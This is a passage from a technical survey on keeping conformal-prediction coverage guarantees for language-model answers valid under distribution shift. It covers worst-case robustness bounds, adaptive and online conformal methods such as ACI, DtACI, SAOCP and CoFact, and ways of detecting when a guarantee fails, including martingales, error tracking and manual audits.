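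This describes some changes to language models well. For example, lower numerical precision might slightly alter all of a model's probabilities and greatly alter a few. But applying the method to changes in the questions requires knowing how far a small change in a question can move its score. Aolaritei and colleagues worked with images, where a small change can mean a little noise in each pixel. Even there, the theoretical limit on the score's movement was too loose to be useful, and they set a smaller one by hand. Text is harder, because adding the word "not" barely changes a question's wording but can reverse its answer.

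They also tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. With suitable values of ε and ρ, the sets reached 90% coverage while containing about seven of the 182 possible classes. But they found those values by measuring coverage on labelled photographs from the new locations, which a user would not have in advance. They left choosing the values automatically to future work.

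### An early application to language models

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) applies a worst-case limit to language models that retrieve relevant examples before answering. It bounds the average risk of an answer, measured from 0 to 1, instead of coverage. In the paper's tests, the risk was 1 minus ROUGE-L, a measure of how much the wording overlaps with a reference answer.

They measured shifts by the Hellinger distance H, which also runs from 0 to 1. For two distributions p and q,

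H² = 1 − Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

If the distance is at most ρ, and the calibration answers have an average risk R with variance V, the risk in use is at most

R + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²)·√V,

plus terms that shrink as the calibration set grows. Suppose each answer is simply right or wrong, and 10% of the calibration answers are wrong. Without the extra terms, the bound on the error rate is as follows.

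| Hellinger distance | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 33% |

The bound rises almost in a straight line because its largest added term, the last one, is nearly proportional to ρ. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 2 7B on four text-generation datasets. Their bound stayed above the measured risk and was still informative at a distance of 0.2. They created the shifts by giving some test examples more weight, so they knew each distance exactly.

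A distance of 0.2 is not very large, since the change of mix in the medical example gives 0.32. In that example, the threshold of 0.72 missed 9.5% of the right answers in calibration and 14.7% in use, but the formula would guarantee only that it misses at most 51%. The bound is valid but loose, because it has to allow for a shift of the same size towards exactly the questions that the sets miss.

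### Who knows the size of the shift?

The main objection to all these methods is that nobody can observe the size of a future shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of setting a robust threshold, all of which take the limit on the shift's size as given. Cauchois and colleagues consider how to choose the right level of robustness perhaps the most obvious open question about their approach.

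If the assumed limit is too small, the guarantee weakens but does not disappear. Suppose a company assumes a chi-squared limit of 0.1 and the real divergence is 0.5. Coverage is still at least 82%, compared with 69% if the company had calibrated at 90% without any margin. Real shifts are also rarely the worst possible ones. Cauchois and colleagues fixed the limit at 0.01 for artificial shifts in nine datasets. On five of them, average coverage stayed above the target even though the actual divergences exceeded the limit, reaching 3.65 in one case.

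One reply to the objection is to estimate the limit on the shift from variation in the available data. Cauchois and colleagues do this by searching the calibration set for large groups of similar cases with unusually low coverage.

1. Describe each case by numerical features and pick many random directions in the space of these features.
2. For each direction, find the slice of cases with the lowest coverage among all slices that hold at least a chosen share of the data, such as a third.
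3. Raise the threshold until coverage in the worst slice reaches the target for most directions, such as 95% of them.
4. Work out which limit ρ corresponds to this threshold.

The reasoning is that future data may differ from the calibration set about as much as parts of that set differ from each other. This is plausible when the mix of familiar subjects changes, but much less so when the model is updated or the sampling temperature changes, because every calibration answer came from the old model with the old settings.

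Past shifts may be a better guide. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examines two replication projects, in which researchers repeated earlier studies on new groups of people. It uses the visible differences between the groups to bound the differences that weighting could not correct. Prediction intervals based on this relationship kept their coverage and were much shorter than alternatives. A company could likewise record how far the mix of questions and the scores moved at each past change, then use the next visible change in the questions to predict the change in the scores. Nobody has shown that the same relationship holds for language models, and a company making its first major update would have no earlier one to learn from.

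The limit can be smaller if it only has to cover changes the company can't see. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, use density ratios to correct for the new mix of questions and apply the worst-case limit only to changes in the relation between questions and answers. They argue that a single limit for both can be far too cautious. However, density ratios are hard to estimate for text, and the remaining limit still has to be set. They suggest estimating it from a few labelled cases from the new conditions, or reporting the prediction sets for a series of limits.

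Another approach is to report the largest shift under which a statement would still hold. Statisticians already do this for other kinds of claims. *The s-value* (2021) defines the smallest shift that would reverse the sign of an estimated effect, and *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) estimates the smallest shift that would make a system's performance unacceptable. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) uses conformal prediction to measure how strong hidden differences between treated and untreated people would have to be to overturn a conclusion.

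The same reasoning applies to a confidence phrase. In the earlier example, a developer established that at least 93.6% of the answers marked "almost certain" were right. The weaker statement "at least 90% are right" still holds if the shift replaces up to 3.6% of those answers with others. Measured by chi-squared divergence, it holds for a shift of up to about 0.022. At that limit, the density ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a given kind of question typically becomes about 15% more or less common. This margin is narrow, and the developer could widen it by claiming only 85%.

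Readers can't tell from such a figure whether the actual shift is smaller. *The s-value* acknowledges that what counts as stable should depend on the shift one expects between settings. It also recommends looking at specific kinds of shift, which may be easier to judge. In the medical example, a threshold of 0.72 covers 84% of the medical answers and 97% of the historical ones, so coverage is at least 90% as long as medical questions make up no more than 54% of the total and nothing else changes. A company can check the share of medical questions in its log without knowing any right answers.

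### Scores that move less

A developer can look for a nonconformity score that changes less when conditions change, instead of raising the threshold. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model's final probabilities and the agreement between its answers become unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, so they based part of their score on the model's internal layers, the stages of computation between the question and the output.

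1. Sample many answers to each question (50 for MMLU-Pro).
2. At every layer, convert the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, as the model normally does only at the last layer. Calculate how improbable the sampled answer is at that layer, once with the question in view and once without it.
3. Subtract the two and add up the differences over all layers. A high total means that reading the question made the answer much more probable.
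4. Rescale the totals for each question to run from 0 to 1, and average them over all samples that gave the same answer.
5. Average the result with the share of samples that gave this answer. The nonconformity score is 1 minus this average.

For example, if 10 of 50 samples give answer B and their rescaled totals average 0.8, then B gets (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, and its nonconformity score is also 0.5. The rest of the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction.

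Wang and colleagues calibrated on one academic discipline in MMLU-Pro and tested on another, using five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared their score with SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method for language models that relies on the models' outputs.

| Averages over five models | SConU-Pro | Internal-layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Sets without the right answer | 14.4% | 11.9% |
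| Answers in a set | 2.17 | 1.80 |

Coverage rose and set size fell for every model. This is better evidence than higher coverage alone, which a method can achieve just by making its sets larger. Set size fell most on difficult transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering. However, the published comparison doesn't give the target error rate, so it is unclear whether either method met it.

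It is also unclear whether the new score is more stable or just better at ranking answers, because Wang and colleagues did not measure how far the distribution of scores moved between disciplines. On medical exam questions without a change of subject, their score reduced misses only slightly compared with SConU-Pro, from 23.2% to 22.6% for one model. The larger gain across disciplines suggests that stability plays some part. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the sets became smaller but missed the right answer about as often as before.

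Wang and colleagues say that their score does not restore the conformal guarantee under a shift. The score could be combined with a worst-case limit, which could be smaller if the scores move less, but someone would still have to choose that limit. A change of temperature would still affect the score, because it depends partly on how often each answer appears among the samples. The score also requires access to the model's internal states, which companies usually don't have when they use a commercial model through its public interface.

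## What can be guaranteed when conditions keep changing?

Weighting and worst-case limits both deal with a single shift, from the calibration data to the conditions in use. A chatbot's conditions change repeatedly, as news breaks, new users arrive and the company updates the model. If someone checks each answer soon after the system gives it, the system can keep correcting its threshold. The resulting guarantee needs no assumption about what changes or by how much.

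### Adjusting the error rate after each answer

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this approach. The target error rate α stays fixed, but the method builds each prediction set with a working error rate αₜ, which it adjusts after every question.

1. Start with a working error rate α₁, usually equal to the target.
2. Build the prediction set for question t as usual, with αₜ in place of α.
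3. When the right answer becomes known, record errₜ, which is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise.
4. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is a step size chosen by the user.

With a target miss rate of 10% and γ = 0.01, each hit raises the working rate by 0.001 and each miss lowers it by 0.009, so nine hits offset one miss. If a model update makes the sets miss 30% of the time, the working rate falls by 0.002 per question on average, and the sets grow until they miss about 10% of the time again.

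The working rate stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because each step is smaller than γ and the rate moves back whenever it leaves the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the set contains every candidate and can't miss, so the rate rises. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the rate falls.

The guarantee comes from adding up all the updates over T questions:

final working rate − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses).

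Dividing by γT gives

α − share of misses = (final working rate − α₁) / (γT).

Because the final rate lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting rate of 0.1 and 1,000 questions, the limit is 0.91/10 = 0.091 for γ = 0.01 and 0.95/50 = 0.019 for γ = 0.05. These limits are loose mainly for too few misses, which is the harmless direction. Too many misses would push the working rate down, and it starts only 0.1 above zero, so the miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γT).

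| Step size γ | Largest distance from the 10% target | Possible share of misses in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.181 | 0% to 12.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.9% to 11.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 8.1% to 10.3% |

This derivation makes no assumptions about the questions, the model or probability, so the limits hold for every possible sequence, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the method and picks each question to defeat it. They also cover covariate shift, concept shift and changes in temperature.

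A developer could control a confidence phrase in the same way. Suppose a system says "almost certain" when the agreement between its samples reaches a cut-off, which starts at 0.8. After each checked answer that carried the phrase, the cut-off rises by 0.009 if the answer was wrong and falls by 0.001 if it was right. By the same sum, at most 12.1% of the first 1,000 "almost certain" answers can be wrong. However, if the cut-off rises above 1, the system stops using the phrase permanently, because it gets no more feedback that could lower the cut-off.

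Gibbs and Candès tested their method on predictions of how much stock prices would move from one day to the next. They used a 90% coverage target and γ = 0.005, and measured coverage over 500-day windows. With a fixed error rate, coverage strayed far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rate, coverage varied no more than would be expected if each prediction had an independent 10% chance of missing.

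They also predicted vote totals in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, in order of time zone from east to west. With a fixed rate, coverage dropped each time the results moved to a new time zone, but with the adaptive version it stayed near 90%.

The choice of nonconformity score still affected coverage. When Gibbs and Candès stopped dividing the prediction error for each stock by the predicted size of the movement, coverage fluctuated much more. The adaptive rule works best when the scores are already fairly stable.

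### What the long-run average leaves out

The bound limits the total number of misses but not when they occur. With γ = 0.01, the working rate takes 12 misses in a row to fall from 0.1 to below zero. If the sets first contain the right answer to 100 easy questions in a row, the rate climbs to 0.2, and 23 consecutive misses become possible. People who ask about a breaking news story could therefore get almost all of the errors.

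The bound doesn't ensure useful sets either. A step size of 10 would keep the share of misses within 0.11 percentage points of the target after 1,000 questions. But if the first set contains the right answer, the working rate jumps from 0.1 to 1.1, and the next set is empty and therefore misses. The rate then falls to −7.9, and the following eight sets contain every candidate. If the first set misses instead, the next nine sets contain every candidate. Either way, each block of ten questions has exactly one miss, and the sets provide almost no information about the answers.

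Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe a simpler version of the same trick in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. They call it "cheating", and it returns the full set 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, whatever the question.

Gibbs and Candès had to add assumptions to get a guarantee for a single question. They considered a simplified model in which conditions follow a stable random process and the scoring rule stays fixed. Even in the most favourable version, with the best γ, the guarantee is weak. If the ideal working rate moves by 0.0001 per question on average, the theorem still allows the chance of a miss on a given question to be typically about 12 percentage points away from 10%. A system could guarantee that about 90% of its next 1,000 sets will contain the right answer, but this doesn't justify saying it is "90% sure" about the next one.

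### Guarantees for shorter periods

Bastani and colleagues' method, MVP, rules out the trick with full and empty sets by requiring that about 90% of the sets it produces at each threshold contain the right answer. Empty sets never contain it, so a method can't use them to balance the full ones.

MVP records past coverage for each threshold on a grid and each group of questions on the user's list, and uses this record to choose the next threshold. The groups can overlap. If a threshold has been used n times within a group, coverage in those cases differs from the target by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√n, and this again holds for any sequence. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves similar results for groups that don't depend on the prediction made in that round. The questions on which a model says "almost certain" could form such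 a group, if the system records the phrase before it builds the set.

These guarantees are still averages over the whole history. In the simulations in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022), MVP worked well when conditions were stable but hardly reacted when they changed. The paper's new method, DtACI, addresses the choice of step size, γ. With a small γ the sets adapt slowly to a change, while with a large one they swing between too small and too large. The best value depends on how fast conditions change.

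DtACI runs several copies of adaptive conformal inference at once, each with a different step size. The tests used eight copies, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. DtACI combines the copies' working rates, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently. In one simulation, where the changes were small, then large, then small again, DtACI adjusted its step size each time. An earlier method, AgACI, which gives old and recent performance similar weight, reacted slowly to the large changes and never returned to a small step size.

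For any stretch of |I| questions, DtACI limits the average squared distance between its working rate and the ideal one to the order of

√(log|I| / |I|) + √(average change in the ideal rate per question).

This gives a limit on coverage if small changes in the working rate change coverage only slightly. The first term shrinks over longer stretches, but the second doesn't, so rapid change still weakens the guarantee. DtACI also has to be tuned to a particular length, and Gibbs and Candès chose 500 rounds. With this tuning, long-run coverage may miss the target slightly, though they found the difference too small to matter in practice.

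*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents SAOCP, a method that handles time periods of every length at once. In every round, SAOCP starts a new copy of an adaptive rule that runs for a limited time. Copies that start after a sudden change begin with the last threshold but don't keep the older performance record.

The guarantee concerns a loss rather than coverage. With a 90% target, a threshold s and a right answer that scores S, the loss is

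- 0.9 × (S − s) if the set misses the answer
- 0.1 × (s − S) if the set contains it.

Over any stretch of k questions, SAOCP's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed threshold for that stretch by at most order √k, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the bound on the excess per question shrinks as the stretch gets longer.

This also exposes the trick with full and empty sets. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and every right answer scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.3 has no loss. Using a threshold of 1 for 90% of the questions and 0 for the rest gives an average loss of 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.09 per question, however long the stretch. But Bhatnagar and colleagues point out that a small excess loss doesn't by itself guarantee good coverage, nor does good coverage guarantee a small excess loss. They prove a separate result for SAOCP's coverage over the whole period.

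*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) lists four methods that address the step size, including these two. All four update using the correct answer after each prediction, which suits stock prices and vote counts because they become public anyway.

### When feedback is wrong or missing

Chatbot users seldom report the right answer after asking a question. A company could ask staff to check some answers, and update the working rate only when they do, but the bound would then apply only to the checked questions.

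Adaptive conformal inference controls the rate of reported misses, so the true rate can differ when feedback is unreliable. If users report only half of the misses, keeping reported misses at 10% means the true rate is 20%. If an automatic checker instead gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, whether or not there was a miss, a reported rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of about 5.6%, and the sets are larger than they need to be. If the checker is wrong 10% of the time, the reported rate reaches its target only when there are no real misses, so the system has to return nearly every candidate.

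*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no feedback. It uses weighted conformal prediction to filter doubtful claims from long answers, and keeps re-estimating the weights as new prompts arrive.

1. Collect n answers whose claims have true or false labels. This calibration set stays the same throughout.
2. When a new prompt arrives, describe the prompt and the model's answer by a list of numerical features φ(z).
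3. Estimate the density ratio as exp(−φ(z)ᵀθ), where θ is a list of adjustable coefficients, one for each feature.
4. Weight the calibration answers by their estimated ratios, compute the threshold and delete the claims that score below it.
5. Use the new prompt and answer, without any labels, to update θ.

CoFact runs several estimators of θ in parallel and averages their estimates, giving more weight to estimators that have recently fitted the data well. The estimators have lifetimes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds, and each restarts from the current weighted average when its lifetime ends. Short-lived estimators can follow sudden changes, while long-lived ones are steadier.

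Doing without labels requires much stronger assumptions than adaptive conformal inference does.

- Only the mix of prompts and answers changes (covariate shift), and no kind of prompt becomes more than a fixed number of times as common as in the calibration set.
- The true density ratio has the exponential form in step 3, with bounded features and coefficients.
- After an initial period, the average estimated weight of the calibration data stays above some positive number.
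- The loss function used to fit the ratio meets a technical condition, which common choices satisfy.

CoFact can therefore follow users whose interests move from mathematics to law, but not an election that makes old answers false.

Under these assumptions, Hu and colleagues state that, with high probability, the share of filtered answers containing a false claim differs from α by at most the order of

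max((V/T)^(2/3), 1/√T) + 1/√n.

Here T is the number of rounds, and V is the total change in the distribution of prompts and answers from round to round. But the published proof supports only an exponent of 1/3 on V/T, not 2/3. If V/T is 0.001, the first term is therefore 0.1 instead of 0.01, before multiplying by the bound's unspecified constants. With either exponent, the gap disappears only if the calibration set grows and V grows more slowly than T.

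This guarantee, like the long-run bound for adaptive conformal inference, applies to the average over the whole period. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold over shorter intervals.

### How CoFact performed

Hu and colleagues first created artificial shifts in two sets of answers. They gradually favoured prompts with longer answers in the medical questions (MedLFQA) and people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer visitors in the short biographies (WikiData). They compared CoFact with Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold and Cherian and colleagues' group-based one. The table shows the results for a linear drift over 2,000 rounds with a 90% target. "Factuality" is the share of filtered answers without a false claim.

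| Method | Medical: factuality | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: factuality | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.811 | 0.912 | 0.884 | 0.780 |
| Group-based threshold | 0.940 | 0.389 | 0.724 | 0.910 |
| CoFact | 0.895 | 0.715 | 0.896 | 0.748 |

On medical questions, the ordinary filter left a false claim in almost 19% of the answers, nearly twice the accepted rate. CoFact came close to the target but deleted about 29% of the claims, compared with 9% for the ordinary filter. On the biographies, the ordinary filter needed much less correction, so CoFact deleted few extra claims. CoFact's averages were also between 0.894 and 0.900 when the mix switched back and forth regularly or at random.

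These tests suited CoFact because Hu and colleagues created the shifts by selecting prompts with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of a few features, the same form that CoFact assumes for the density ratio.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from tracking the changes. In one comparison, the mix of medical questions differed from the calibration set but stayed the same throughout the test. A single density ratio fitted to all the test questions should do well here, yet it reached a factuality of only 0.859, while CoFact reached 0.904. CoFact also kept fewer claims, 71% compared with 86%. Tracking can't explain CoFact's advantage when the mix isn't changing, so its thresholds may have been higher for some other reason. On the biographies, the two methods were almost equal.

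Hu and colleagues also tested adaptive conformal inference, giving it the correct labels after each medical answer. Under linear drift with a step size of γ = 0.0005, it reached a factuality of 0.882 and kept 75% of the claims, similar to CoFact's results without labels. With γ = 0.01, it reached 0.986 but kept only 13%. They concluded that the method needs careful tuning.

That last result can't come from the rule Gibbs and Candès published. With so few errors, the working rate would have passed 1 within about 1,200 of the 2,000 rounds, and the filter would then have kept every claim. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how sensitive the adaptive method is to γ.

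For a more realistic test, Hu and colleagues built WildChat+, a set of 1,450 prompts from a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They selected prompts answerable from Wikipedia and used its articles to label the claims. The topics changed noticeably over time. They calibrated on the earlier half of the data and tested on the later half.

CoFact fell short of the 90% target during the first 50 steps, when it had seen few new prompts, and came close to it after about 150. The single threshold stayed below the target for most of the test. The group-based threshold kept more claims but did much worse on factuality. A system faces the same early shortfall after every abrupt change, so if users' topics changed completely every 100 prompts, CoFact might never come close to the target.

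The labels can also be disputed. Hu and colleagues' main example of a successful deletion is the word "open-source" in a description of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft publishes most of the editor's code under an open-source licence but distributes the finished editor under a proprietary one, so the claim is arguably half true.

Online density ratios could also keep confidence phrases up to date. If medical questions became more common, a system that tracked the change could adjust the accuracy it reports for "almost certain" without new labels, provided the model was still as accurate as before within each subject.

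### Models that keep learning

That condition fails when a company continues to train its model. Training on a new subject can improve the model's answers on that subject but make it forget some of what it learned earlier. *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) develops a conformal method for models trained on one subject after another.

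1. From each subject, hold back questions with known answers that the model never trains on.
2. After every training stage, have the latest model answer the held-back calibration questions again.
3. When a batch of new questions arrives, sort them by subject according to how close their embeddings are to the average embedding of each subject.
4. Correct the resulting counts for sorting errors. The calibration questions show how often the method mistakes one subject for another.
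5. Weight or resample the calibration questions to match the estimated mix, and compute the threshold.

The second step deals with the change in the model, and the remaining steps deal with the change in the questions. The method assumes that, within each subject, the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable.

Zhou and Cheng tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They split TriviaQA's questions into five subjects, including entertainment and geography, with 10,000 training questions and 1,000 calibration questions for each. Their estimates of the number of test questions in each subject were off by 1% to 11%.

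For Llama-3.1-8B, geography was the most recent subject and relatively easy. Without correction, coverage was above the target when geography questions dominated the test and below it when harder entertainment questions did. Both weighting and resampling brought coverage close to the target.

When the model's sampled answers are too scattered, the method also lets it decline to answer or adds "can't answer" to the set. The sets could still be long, averaging 3.4 answers for a 90% target and 8.0 for a 95% target when subjects were evenly mixed.

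Zhou and Cheng recognise that answering all the calibration questions again after every stage takes a lot of computation. Reusing the old model's answers would avoid this, but scores from different versions of a model aren't exchangeable. The guarantee therefore applies to one version at a time, and a model that learned continuously from its conversations would need almost constant recalibration.

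The answer key may need updating too. Companies often retrain models because facts have changed, and an outdated key would make the new model's correct answers look like mistakes. Rerunning the calibration questions can't reveal this, so someone has to check the key.

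## How can a system tell that its guarantee no longer holds?

Suppose a company tells its users that at least 90% of its answer sets contain the right answer, and then the facts, the users or the model change. Adaptive conformal inference would correct the threshold, but only if someone keeps checking answers. A company that uses a fixed threshold or a tested phrase instead needs a way to tell when it should withdraw its statement. It can look for signs in a single question, a stream of questions or the error rate.

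### Is this question unusual?

A test for a single question needs a number u that measures how unusual the question is without using its right answer. The question's conformal p-value has the same form as the p-values in conformal alignment:

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with u at least as high) / (n + 1).

When the new question is exchangeable with the others, its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. If a system withholds its statement of confidence in those cases, it does so for at most 5% of exchangeable questions.

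*SConU* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) applied this test to language models. Its u is the entropy of the model's answers, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ can be the share of sampled answers that are option k. The entropy is 0 when all samples agree and 2.3 when ten options are equally common. If the test's p is too low, the system declines to answer.

One test of SConU used Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro with a target error rate of 28%. With a threshold calibrated on psychology questions, the prediction sets missed the right answer to 83% of the mathematics questions. After SConU removed the unusual questions, the sets missed the right answer to 15% of the rest.

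The paper doesn't report how many questions SConU removed. Wang and colleagues used 28% as the cut-off for p, so the method can refuse up to 28% of ordinary questions. Removing questions on which the samples disagree usually lowers the miss rate even without a shift. It doesn't guarantee coverage for the remaining questions, because the calibration set hasn't gone through the same selection.

A stricter version, SConU-Pro, counts only calibration questions whose prediction sets contain the right answer. It kept the miss rate within 28% for every pair of subjects, which the first version did not quite do. Wang and colleagues argue that its p-values are still valid, but leaving questions out can only make a p-value smaller. If the 28% of calibration questions with the highest entropy are all misses, SConU-Pro refuses about 56% of ordinary questions.

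Neither version detects confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two questions can have the same entropy even if most of the sampled answers are right for one question and wrong for the other.

### Betting against exchangeability

A single unusual question is weak evidence of a shift, but a run of them is stronger. A conformal test martingale combines this evidence and measures it by the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets that the cases are not exchangeable. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviewed the methods then known for testing exchangeability as cases arrive, all of which use such martingales.

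*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) used conformal test martingales to decide when a model needs retraining.

1. Give each new case a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as its own. A small random adjustment spreads the p-values evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Start with a capital of 1 and bet on low p-values, which mean unusually high scores. Each case multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p.
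3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100.

If the cases are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, whatever came before. The average factor is then 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%, however long the betting continues.

Suppose the scores of right answers rise after a model update.

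| Question | p-value | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.38 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3.07 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 4.30 |

At this rate, the capital would pass 100 at the 19th question. But a gambler who makes the same bet on 100 ordinary questions typically ends up with about 0.01, and has to win back the loss before an alarm is possible. Vovk and colleagues therefore spread the capital over several bets and leave part of it unbet. They also describe the CUSUM procedure, which compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, but with a limit of 10,000 the first one comes after at least 10,000 cases on average.

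One experiment tested the martingales on models that predict wine quality, switching from white wines to red. With a neural network, the median delay before the alarm was 55 wines when the score was the signed prediction error, and 88 when the score ignored the error's sign. A test that used only each wine's distance from the training data, and no quality ratings, needed 29. But this kind of test also raises an alarm when the model predicts the new cases well.

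### Tracking the error rate

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) focuses on distinguishing harmful shifts from harmless ones, using a method that compares error rates directly.

1. Use labelled questions from normal conditions to compute an upper limit U on the usual miss rate.
2. As right answers to new questions become known, update a lower limit L on the average miss rate in use.
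3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U by more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percentage points.

If U has a 2.5% chance of being too low and L has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if conditions keep drifting. An ordinary confidence limit would not be enough for L, because recalculating it after every case gives it many chances to be too high. In a simulation where the false alarm rate was supposed to stay within 10%, the ordinary calculation soon exceeded that rate.

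Podkopaev and Ramdas tested prediction sets for photographs with three strengths of artificial fog. With a 5-point tolerance, only the densest fog consistently triggered the alarm. The lighter fog also changed the photographs, but coverage stayed close enough to the target.

The method tracks the average since launch, so a long good record delays the alarm. If 10% of the first 1,000 sets miss the correct answer and 30% miss it after that, the average passes 15% only after about 333 more questions, and allowing for chance makes the delay longer. Starting new tests along the way shortens the delay, but the system will occasionally raise false alarms.

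Podkopaev and Ramdas also found that conformal test martingales behaved similarly whether a slow drift was harmful or harmless. The martingales missed a harmful shift that came before the first case, because all the cases they compared were alike. Vovk and colleagues avoid missing such a shift by running the martingale through the calibration set first.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales at once. One uses only the inputs, which for a language model would be the questions, and the other also uses the right answers. When the first detects a change, the method starts weighting the calibration cases by estimated density ratios. If the second then stays low, the weighting has corrected for the shift. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have changed too much for weighting to help. An alarm from the second alone points to concept shift. *Testing for concept shift online*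 (2020) separates the causes in another way, by comparing each case only with others that have the same right answer.

In tests on three datasets, including medical spending and bicycle rentals, the martingales detected concept shift after an average of 115 to 192 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method took 475 to 813 cases when both methods were limited to a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The gap was much smaller when both could raise occasional false alarms. These tests used small neural networks that predict numbers, so the delays may differ for language models.

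### When the questions look the same

Without correct answers to check against, none of these tests can detect a pure concept shift. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) gives the example "Does long-term antibiotic use help prevent recurrent urinary tract infections in children?" A 2011 review found too little evidence to tell. By 2019, an updated review concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small.

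A model that learned the 2011 verdict would give the same answer to this question in 2018 and 2020, with the same probabilities and entropy. SConU would therefore give the same p-value both times, although the answer had become wrong.

Accepted answers in medicine often change. Of 1,535 questions that researchers had reviewed more than once, 512 had received a new verdict. Vladika and colleagues tested eight models, all now superseded, which gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of those 512 questions.

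*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which only the relation between cases and outcomes changed. All of its label-free indicators stayed exactly the same, so they could not detect the change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a guarantee for a monitor based on disagreement between models, but only under assumptions about how the data change.

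### The cost of checking by hand

Someone therefore has to check a random sample of answers. The number needed depends on the smallest drop in coverage that the company wants to notice. For a single audit, it is approximately

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the promised coverage and p₁ is the lower coverage to detect. The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing the drop, which statisticians call the power of the test. For 90% against 80%, the part in square brackets is (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)/0.1, or about 8.3, and its square is 69.

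| Coverage has fallen from 90% to | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 87% | about 670 |
| 89% | about 5,700 |

With 70 answers, the company would raise an alarm if 12 or more sets missed. This would happen 4% of the time if coverage were still 90%. If coverage had fallen to 80%, it would happen 77% of the time, slightly less than the 80% given by the approximate formula. At five minutes per answer, the audit takes about six hours. Detecting a drop to 87% would take about 56 hours, and some calibration sets give coverage a percentage point or two below 90% even without a shift.

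By the same formula, someone has to check about 92 "almost certain" answers to notice that their accuracy has fallen from 96% to 90%.

Repeating an audit increases the risk of a false alarm. Over 20 weekly audits without any change, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A limit like Podkopaev and Ramdas's avoids this increase but needs more answers to detect the same drop. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) notes that such continuous tests also take longer to detect smaller rises in the error rate.

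An audit of the whole service can also miss a drop in one subject. If law makes up a tenth of the questions and its coverage falls from 90% to 60%, overall coverage falls only to 87%. Checking 70 answers in each of ten subjects would easily detect the drop in law, but would require checking 700 answers in total.

### Labels from another model

A company could avoid this work by having a second language model check the answers. Vladika and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn the conclusions of medical reviews into verdicts. Two people checked 100 of these verdicts and found 92 correct.

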